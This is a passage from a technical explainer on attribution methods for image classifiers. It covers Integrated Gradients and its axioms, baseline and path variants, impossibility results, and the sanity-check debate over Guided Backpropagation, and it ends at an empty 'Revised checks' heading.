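It is hard to tell by experiment whether a flaw lies in the attribution method or in the model, so Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

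| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero attribution. A pixel that never affects the score gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built. |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
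| Completeness | The attributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two pixels never changes the score, and they have equal values in the image and in the baseline, they get equal attributions. |

The plain gradient fails the first part of sensitivity. If the baseline is the four-tile image with only tile a hidden, revealing tile a raises the score from 0.7 to 1, but its gradient at the full image is zero. Integrated Gradients attributes 0.3 to tile a, as completeness requires. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, handles saturation by comparing the image with a reference, but it fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT attributions.

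### How the path divides an interaction

The axioms other than symmetry hold for any path from the baseline to the image, not just a straight one, provided the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel's value at each step and adds up the results. The choice of path can change the attributions when inputs interact, as in the score f = x₁ × x₂.

When the score is x₁x₂ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 1, but raising either input alone would leave it at 0. On the straight path both inputs equal α, so the derivative with respect to x₁, which is x₂, also equals α. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so x₁ has an attribution of 1/2, and the same calculation gives 1/2 for x₂. If x₁ rises first and x₂ afterwards, the attribution of x₁ is 0, because the derivative is 0 while x₂ is still 0. The attribution of x₂ is 1, because x₁ is already 1 while x₂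 rises. On both paths, the attributions add up to the full change in the score.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones and averages each input's effect on the score over every possible order. It also gives each input 1/2 for this product, but the two methods often differ. For example, if the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit and the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

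### Repairing the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues presented Integrated Gradients as the only method that satisfies all their axioms. They argued that only path methods satisfy the axioms other than symmetry, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry. Later work found counterexamples to both claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) sets out what is needed to repair them.

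The first step came from economics, where the same mathematics divides a shared cost among its users. Applying it to neural networks requires an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no pixel may get a negative attribution if moving any pixel from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the score. The methods that remain are averages over monotone paths, along which no pixel's value ever moves back towards its baseline. The Shapley value is one of these averages, so Integrated Gradients is not the only method that satisfies the axioms.

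The second step fails because symmetry applies only to pixels that have equal values in both the image and the baseline. A method can use a straight path in those cases and a curved path in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep the same shape for every image and baseline. Integrated Gradients is then the only symmetric method among those that use a single monotone path.

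Another of their results replaces symmetry with proportionality and does not assume a single path. Proportionality means that if the score depends only on the total of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's credit is proportional to its size. In the four-tile model, the score depends on the total of 0.6a, 0.6b and 0.1c, so proportional credit divides the score of 1 in the ratio 6 : 6 : 1, which gives 0.4615, 0.4615 and 0.0769. This rules out the Shapley value, which gives 0.4667, 0.4667 and 0.0667.

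Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a model, and they doubt that a single best method exists. The repaired theorems show which assumptions lead to Integrated Gradients, and someone who rejects proportionality has no reason to prefer 0.0769 to 0.0667 for tile c. The method is also undefined for some functions, such as the maximum of two inputs when both rise together from 0 to 1. The inputs are equal at every point of the path, and the maximum has no derivative where they are equal.

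### What the baseline decides

The factor x − x′ is zero for any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets zero attribution even if the classifier depends on it. Multiplying a gradient map by the image causes the same problem.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline image that scores close to zero and carries no signal. The second condition rules out adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes designed to push the score to zero, because the map would partly describe those changes. A black image meets both conditions for many networks. An image of random noise can too, although the researchers expected black to give cleaner pictures of edges.

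Baselines that score near zero can produce different attributions, so the score alone is not enough to choose one. For example, f = x₁ × x₂ is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0). For the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) attributes 1/2 to each variable, while (1, 0) attributes 1 to x₂ and 0 to x₁, because x₁ doesn't change along the path.

The four-tile image with only b hidden shows how a second baseline can help. Its score is 0.7.

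| Baseline | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles hidden (score 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| All tiles shown (score 1) | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |

From the all-hidden baseline, b gets no credit. From the all-shown baseline, b is the only tile that changes, and it gets −0.3 because its absence lowers the score by that much. The average includes both effects, and its total is the image's score minus the average score of the baselines, rather than minus the score of a single baseline.

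### Changing the baseline or changing the path

Many variants of Integrated Gradients aim to produce cleaner maps or to give credit to dark pixels. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, sort them by the baselines they use and the path they take from baseline to image. Two other proposals from 2026, Spectral Integrated Gradients and Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients, also fit this scheme.

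| Method | Baseline | Path to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | One fixed image, usually black | Straight |
| Expected Gradients | Random images from a dataset | Straight |
| Expected Gaussian IG | Random noise | Straight |
| Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients | Random points between black and the image | Straight |
| Guided IG | Black | Pixels with the smallest gradients move first |
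| Stick-Breaking Path Integration | Black | Each pixel moves at its own random pace, averaged over many paths |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | Black | Dominant structure first, fine detail last |
| Blur IG | A heavily blurred copy of the image | Gradual sharpening |
| Generative flows | Noise computed from the image | A curve traced by an image generator |

The attributions sum to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for the baseline, so for a given image, the baseline determines their total. The path affects only how that total is divided among the pixels. If the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, every path gives the same attributions.

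In Guided IG and Stick-Breaking Path Integration, each pixel moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing direction. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore never changes and still gets zero attribution. A path through blurred or generated images can brighten the pixel and then darken it again, so the pixel can get a nonzero attribution.

### Do generated paths help?

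Generative explainers require the most computation of these variants. Their proponents argue that a straight line from black passes through unnaturally dark photographs, which are unlike the classifier's training images and may produce unreliable gradients. A diffusion or flow-matching model, which turns noise into realistic images, can provide a different path. Running the model backwards on a photograph produces a noise image that the model would turn into that photograph, and the intermediate images form the path.

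This method replaces the black baseline with noise and the straight line with a curve, so a gain over ordinary Integrated Gradients could come from either change. Kavak and Wachinger first question the theory behind the curve. One justification relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If the cost is squared distance, the optimal path between a noise image and its paired photograph is a straight line. With a generator that achieved this optimum, the method would reduce to Integrated Gradients with a special baseline.

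They then removed the parts of the generative method one at a time. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 from a dataset of pet breeds and 1,020 from a dataset of flowers, all correctly classified. Their classifiers were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. They tried two generators, the flow-matching model PixelDiT and a diffusion model from OpenAI. Five of the nine metrics concern faithfulness and include a subtractive and an additive test. Three measure whether the map falls on the object, and the last compares the maps for two classes. The three object metrics can't be computed for the flower images, which have no object outlines, so there are 48 comparisons for each pair of methods.

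The first comparison kept the generator's noise baselines but used a straight path. The second kept the straight path but shuffled the baselines, so each photograph got noise computed from a different photograph. The third dropped the generator, drew one new noise image from a Gaussian distribution and clipped its values to the pixel range. The last also used no generator and tested whether it is better to use extra computation for more baselines or for more paths.

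| Comparison | Generator | First better | No difference detected | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line vs generated curve | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled vs own baselines, straight lines | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| Fresh noise and straight line vs full generative method | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
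| 16 noise baselines vs 16 random paths from one noise baseline | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The diffusion model's curves clearly made the maps worse. Pairing each photograph with its own noise did not help with either generator, and shuffling the pairs improved the subtractive test in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and generator. Overall, a straight line from a single noise image did better than both full generative methods, using about the same number of classifier gradients and without running a generator.

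The case against PixelDiT's curves is weaker than the summary of Kavak and Wachinger suggests. In the 30 faithfulness comparisons, the straight line won none and lost 11. Its losses included all six comparisons on monotonicity correlation, which measures whether pixels with larger attributions matter more to the output. The straight line averaged 0.241 on this metric and the curve averaged 0.277 from the same baselines, so the curve did improve the score. The average differences on the other faithfulness metrics were small, such as 0.0006 on the subtractive test. The straight line's ten wins were all on metrics that don't measure faithfulness.

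Averages over the six combinations of dataset and classifier show how the methods compare in size:

| Method | Subtractive test (lower is better) | Additive test (higher is better) | Correlation of predicted and observed changes (higher is better) | Similarity of maps for different classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
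| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.478 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.530 |
| Generated path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
| Generated path, diffusion | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.613 |
| One noise baseline, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| One noise baseline, 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
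| 16 noise baselines, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

The last row shows Expected Gaussian IG, which ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. For flowers and ResNet-50, however, Expected Gradients beat it on two of the faithfulness metrics, 0.560 to 0.521 and 0.541 to 0.524.

Part of its lead comes from using 16 times as many gradients as the single-path methods. Kavak and Wachinger did not average the generative methods over 16 baselines, so their results do not show whether those methods would improve as much. Averaging 16 random paths from one baseline produced roughly three quarters of the gain on the subtractive test and well over half on the additive test. The correlation improved mainly because of the extra baselines, but even 0.207 is low for a map meant to predict how the score changes.

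The tests may also favour noise baselines over black ones. They replace removed pixels with the dataset's mean colour, which Kavak and Wachinger chose so that it would not coincide with the black baseline. On their scale from −1 to 1, the ImageNet mean is −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue. The noise baselines average 0, close to this mean, while the black baseline is at −1. Methods that start from noise therefore measure contributions from nearly the same reference point as the tests, which could inflate their lead over methods that start from black. This does not affect the comparisons of straight and generated paths, because both start from noise.

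### Two rival proposals

The best evidence that the path can matter comes from a method that keeps a black baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a straight path introduces fine texture and noise too early, which produces erratic gradients. They use singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a vertical and a horizontal profile. Their path fades in the patterns from strongest to weakest, with some overlap.

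This can give black pixels credit even though the baseline is black. In a two-by-two image with three white pixels of value 1 and one black pixel of value 0, the strongest pattern alone gives the black pixel a value of 0.45, and the weaker pattern cancels it. With the recommended overlap, the black pixel brightens to about 0.41 along the path before it returns to 0.

Kim, Lee and colleagues scored each method by its additive result minus its subtractive result, so higher is better. On ImageNet with the ResNet18 classifier, the spectral path scored 0.342, Blur IG 0.312 and ordinary Integrated Gradients 0.159. The spectral path came first in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and took about 16% more computing time than the straight line. Both it and ordinary Integrated Gradients use a black baseline, so its gain over ordinary Integrated Gradients must come from the path.

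That result limits Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion to the paths they tested. Neither study compared a spectral path with a straight line from random noise, so whether the spectral path is better is still unknown. The obvious next experiment is to run both paths from the same noise baselines. Kim, Lee and colleagues claim only that the decomposition is the best way to reconstruct an image from few patterns, which does not make the resulting map faithful.

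*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws many baselines from the line between black and the image. It proves that averaging the attributions over these baselines is the same as following the original line once with more weight on later gradients. If the baselines are spread evenly, the gradient at point α gets weight α. The attributions then add up to the image's score minus the average score along the line. In the four-tile model, a and b get 0.178 each and c gets 0.030, for a total of 0.385.

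Kamalov and colleagues mainly claim that this cuts the variance caused by noisy gradients to a third. But it also shrinks the attributions. If the gradient is constant apart from noise, the attribution falls to a half and its standard deviation to 0.58 of their original values, so the noise is larger relative to the signal. The method also gives more weight to gradients near the finished image, where a saturated score has stopped rising. A black pixel still gets an attribution of zero. Kamalov and colleagues tested the method on three small formulas and no image classifier. The case for it is much weaker than the case for random noise baselines.

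### The impossibility theorem

All these variants try to improve the attributions, but there are questions none can answer reliably. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who uses a pixel's attribution to predict whether brightening the pixel slightly would raise or lower the score. Any prediction rule has two worst-case success rates, one for models whose score rises and one for models whose score falls. Tossing a coin gives rates of 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0, so the rates add up to 1 in both cases. The theorem states that no rule can exceed that sum if the attributions are complete and linear.

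An integrated gradients attribution does not determine how the score responds to a small change in a pixel. For example, a one-pixel model might have a score of 0 at the baseline, where the pixel value is 0, and a score of 0.5 at the image, where it is 1. Completeness makes the attribution 0.5 however the score changes in between. In one such model, the score rises steadily with a slope of 0.5. In a second, it rises to 0.55 at a pixel value of 0.9, then falls with a slope of −0.5, passing through 0.5 at the image. In a third, it reaches 0.5 at 0.9 and stays flat. The attribution is the same in all three, but brightening the image's pixel slightly raises the first score, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. Linearity extends the problem to whole images, because in a model that adds up one-pixel functions, each pixel must get the attribution it would get by itself.

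The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the small range of changes being considered, as black usually does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to behave in any chosen way near the image and vary freely elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Under these conditions, a positive attribution does not imply that brightening the pixel raises the class score, and a zero attribution does not imply that the model ignores the pixel.

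The theorem still applies when the attributions are averaged over baselines, because it allows a distribution of baselines. It also applies to curved paths between fixed endpoints, because it uses linearity only for models that add up one-pixel functions, and every path gives the same result for those models. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which gives the correct answer if the change is small enough.

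The theorem concerns the worst model a network could represent, but people explain trained classifiers, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether increasing a pixel's value would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also did little better than chance, so the poor results cannot be attributed specifically to completeness and linearity. The experiment changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region. Reading by region does not restore a guarantee, however, because the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

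A better reply is that Integrated Gradients measures contribution, while the theorem concerns sensitivity. The method divides the difference between two scores among the pixels and isn't defined to predict the effect of a small change. This defence is sound, but it means giving up the common practice of using the maps to predict such effects. The attributions also don't reliably show the effect of removing part of an image. Tile c gets 0.0769, though hiding it from the full image doesn't change the score. For a linear model, or any sum of one-pixel functions, a pixel's attribution does equal the effect of resetting it to its baseline value, so Integrated Gradients would be safer to use on a network close to that form.

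Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. The worst-case number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this brute-force search is impractical for a whole photograph.

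## Guided Backpropagation, and whether its maps depend on what the model learned

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average ordinary gradients taken at several images. Guided Backpropagation uses one backward pass on the original image, but changes how the gradient passes through each ReLU. Its maps look like clean line drawings of the object. Critics argue that a network with random weights can produce much the same drawing.

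### Three rules for a ReLU

Guided backpropagation grew out of the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit deep in a network. The deconvnet sets all other activations in that unit's layer to zero and sends the remaining one back down to the pixels. Where the network uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, the deconvnet first returns each value to its original position, which the forward pass recorded. It then applies a ReLU to the backward signal, followed by flipped copies of the layer's filters. Zeiler and Fergus included the ReLU because activations in the forward pass are never negative, and they thought a valid reconstruction shouldn't be negative either.

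Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this procedure is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Plain backpropagation passes the gradient wherever the unit's input was positive. The deconvnet ignores the input and passes the gradient wherever the gradient itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity*, by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), combined the two conditions and called the result Guided Backpropagation. If x is the input to the ReLU and R is the gradient arriving from above, the three rules are

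$$\text{plain: } \mathbf{1}[x>0]\,R \qquad \text{deconvnet: } \mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R \qquad \text{guided: } \mathbf{1}[x>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a layer of four units, they work as follows:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient from above | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
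| Plain backpropagation | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because a deconvnet uses the positions of the maxima recorded during max pooling, and their ImageNet network had no max pooling. Without those positions, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers. When they added pooling to the trained network, Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without it. It also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on a network trained with pooling from the start. This evidence was all visual, and it concerned what activates a unit, not which pixels a classification depends on.

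### Why the result is not a gradient

A negative gradient at a unit means the unit's activity lowers the score. Springenberg and colleagues blocked these gradients to show only what excites the chosen unit. Blocking them also removes grain from the map. In plain backpropagation, a pixel's gradient is a sum of positive and negative contributions from many paths, which partly cancel in an irregular way. The guided rule lets only positive signals through each ReLU, so much less cancels.

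Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is an "imputed" gradient and not a true one. A score with two pixels shows that it need not be the gradient of any function at all:

$$f(x, y) = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(y))$$

At x = 2 and y = 1, the score is 1 and its gradient is 1 for x and −1 for y. The guided map gives 1 for x but 0 for y, although raising y lowers the score. At x = 2 and y = 3, the outer ReLU is inactive and the guided map is 0 for both. So the guided value for y is zero everywhere, while the guided value for x depends on y. No continuous function has these slopes, because a continuous function whose slope in y is always zero does not depend on y, so its slope in x cannot depend on y either.

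When the four-tile model is written as 1 − ReLU(1 − z), with z = 0.6a + 0.6b + 0.1c, the guided rule gives every tile zero, whether or not the score is saturated. The gradient reaching the model's only ReLU from above is always −1, and the rule discards negative gradients. With only c and d shown, the plain gradient is 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for a, b, c and d, but the guided map is still blank.

But the same score can be written as z − ReLU(z − 1). Now z reaches the output directly, and the guided rule blocks only the gradient through the second term, which caps the score. The guided map becomes 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for every image, including the full one, where the true gradient is zero. Guided Backpropagation therefore violates the axiom of implementation invariance.

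### The image-reconstruction argument

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps look like clean drawings because both methods partly reconstruct the input image. Using a trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional classifier, they computed maps of a tabby cat photograph for the top class and for several classes picked at random. The plain gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the guided and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

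Their proof concerns a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, followed by a layer that turns the activations into class logits. Every weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Consider one small patch y of the image. Let $w_i$ be the i-th filter and $V_i$ the weight that connects its unit at this position to the chosen logit. The patch's share of the guided map is

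$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{ReLU}(V_i)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

With many filters, this sum is close to N times its average value. Since $V_i$ and $w_i$ are independent, the average is a product of two simpler ones. The average of ReLU(V) is a positive constant. The other factor is the average of all filters that respond to the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

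The average of the filters that respond to a patch is the patch itself, up to a scale factor. For example, if the patch has a bright left pixel and a black right one, a filter responds only if its left weight is positive. Its right weight is as often negative as positive, so the right weights cancel in the average and the left ones remain. Adding the patches back together gives an approximate copy of the image, whichever logit the calculation started from.

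This requires both conditions in the guided rule. Under plain backpropagation, $V_i$ keeps its sign and averages to zero, so the map is noise. Under the deconvnet rule, the sum includes filters that did not respond to the patch, so the filters average to zero instead. Max pooling changes the deconvnet's result because the largest value in a window usually belongs to a unit that did respond, so using the recorded positions has approximately the same effect as the missing condition.

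The number of filters needed grows with the size of each filter. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. Their experiments agree with the theory. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, the guided map showed a recognisable cat, while the other two maps were noise. In a random network without convolutions, where each hidden unit is connected to the whole image, all three maps were noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller version of the image, this kind of network gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters did.

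The proof assumes random weights, so it does not cover the trained networks that people want to explain. Nie and colleagues extend it to these networks with two observations. First, trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the map reproduces only part of the image. Second, the weights leading into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have nearly the same distribution, so they infer that the maps for all units in that layer are nearly the same. This inference is weak, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply those weights to different parts of the image.

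The experiments on trained networks are better evidence. Nie and colleagues found that, over 10,000 ImageNet images, the distance between the maps for two random classes was much smaller for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet than for the gradient. The small distance for the guided maps is the more informative result. The gradient's large distance proves little, because two unrelated noise patterns are also far apart and the distance was large in an untrained network too. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", and the guided map stayed almost the same.

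They also loaded trained weights into only some of the layers. When the convolutional layers were trained, the guided map was almost the same whether the final dense layers were trained or random. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer, the map turned blurry. So the map depends mainly on the learned filters that select which patches come through, and hardly on the layers that turn those patches into a class.

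### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of comparison into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Their weight-randomisation check replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. A second version randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. The label-randomisation check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

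"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight check on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, and on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one with MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). It ran the label check only on the two smaller networks. It measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels, one using signed attributions and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. All four were near zero between gradient maps and random noise, so a high value is meaningful.

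| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed at once, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change in any network | Changed visibly, but still highlighted most of the digit |

SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially after label shuffling. Overall, however, Adebayo and colleagues list as passing only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. They list Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM as failing. In one example, an Inception v4 network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with entirely random weights.

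Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which uses no model. Its output looks much like a guided map and often falls on the object. They also show how convolution alone can produce edges, using a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. This pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the edge shows up even with random weights.

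### Integrated Gradients and the missing signs

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients started a dispute before the final paper appeared. An earlier version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), found that the maps of random and trained networks were similar both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that two choices in the analysis had produced this similarity.

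One problem with the rank correlation was that it included pixels whose attribution could not change. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives those pixels zero attribution for any network. These shared zeros raise the correlation. Two vectors of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell from near 1 to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. It stayed there because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. Multiplying the same digits by two unrelated random vectors gave a correlation of 0.424.

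The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Adebayo and colleagues report the same drop for signed attributions in their final paper, but maintain that a person could still mistake a random network's map for a trained network's by eye.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues isolated the cause by removing the multiplier (*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, 2021). On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random once three layers had random weights, and their SSIM was almost half that of the ordinary version. Rank correlation was close to zero for both versions after the first layer, so it showed no such difference. Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on the similarity measure. Its attribution values depend on the weights, but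 much of the shape of an unsigned heatmap can come from the photograph.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same effect in the product of gradient and input, where a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of a VGG-19 network were randomised. It proposes a modified product whose map goes almost blank when only the output layer is randomised.

### Is the task to blame?

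Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images could by itself make a method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a faithful map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a faithful map of a random network may do so too. The two maps would then look alike even though the method is faithful. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could have the same effect. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the model learns and which images the test uses.

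To remove it, they designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere a random one would not:

| Images | What the network had to identify | Guided and plain maps of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether part of the digit was missing | Guided map clearly different from a random network's |
| Digits with an added rectangle, an added circle or nothing | The shape, or in a second network the digit | Both highlighted the relevant object |
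| Two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon | The object from one of two groups of classes | Both highlighted only the relevant photograph |

On the paired photographs, maps from random networks and from networks that were only pretrained covered both halves, while maps from the network trained on the task covered only the half with the espresso. Guided and plain backpropagation did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in this check to prefer either.

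Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples and report no similarity scores. Their paired photographs still rule out the claim that guided maps are independent of the model, since the photographs were the same and only the weights differed. The result is compatible with the class-insensitivity that Nie and colleagues found, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whose filters may have learned to let different patches through, while Nie and colleagues compared maps for different classes within one network. A harder test would use a network trained to recognise both the espresso and the baboon, because the guided map would have to move from one photograph to the other when only the chosen class changed.

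### What an unchanged map means

A map ought to change only if the thing it measures has changed. Suppose randomisation happens to swap the weights of tiles a and c in the four-tile model, so the score becomes min(1, 0.1a + 0.6b + 0.6c). The maps for tiles a, b, c and d, with all tiles hidden as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, are:

| Method | Image | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
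| Gradient | All tiles shown | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| | c and d shown | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| Guided, cap written as 1 − ReLU(1 − z) | All tiles shown | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| | c and d shown | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | All tiles shown | 0.46, 0.46, 0.08, 0 | 0.08, 0.46, 0.46, 0 |
| | c and d shown | 0, 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0 |

The plain gradient is correct for the full image, but it fails the check because both models are flat there. With c and d shown, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while the guided map stays blank, which is a real failure. A map of random numbers would pass the check because it would change every time.

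Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, develop both problems for real networks. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers trained for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, it cannot affect the output through the random layers above, so a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group outweighs it only about 3% of the time. In networks with connections that skip layers, part of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

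They also prove that a map of independent noise gets close to the best possible SSIM score in this check. The check therefore favours the plain gradient, whose grain resembles noise, and a method can improve its score by becoming less informative.

Binder and colleagues began with a contradiction between two tests of Guided Backpropagation. It did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation check. But when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the class probability fell faster with Guided Backpropagation's maps than with those of the other three methods. This is evidence in its favour, though blurring mostly removes edges and texture, which guided maps highlight. An edge detector, which was not among the methods compared, would be a useful control.

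They advise using the check only to establish whether randomisation affects a map at all, and not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and it preserves the original finding about the X-rays. If two guided maps are indistinguishable and one comes from an entirely random network, we cannot use the other to find out what its network learned about bones.

### Revised checks

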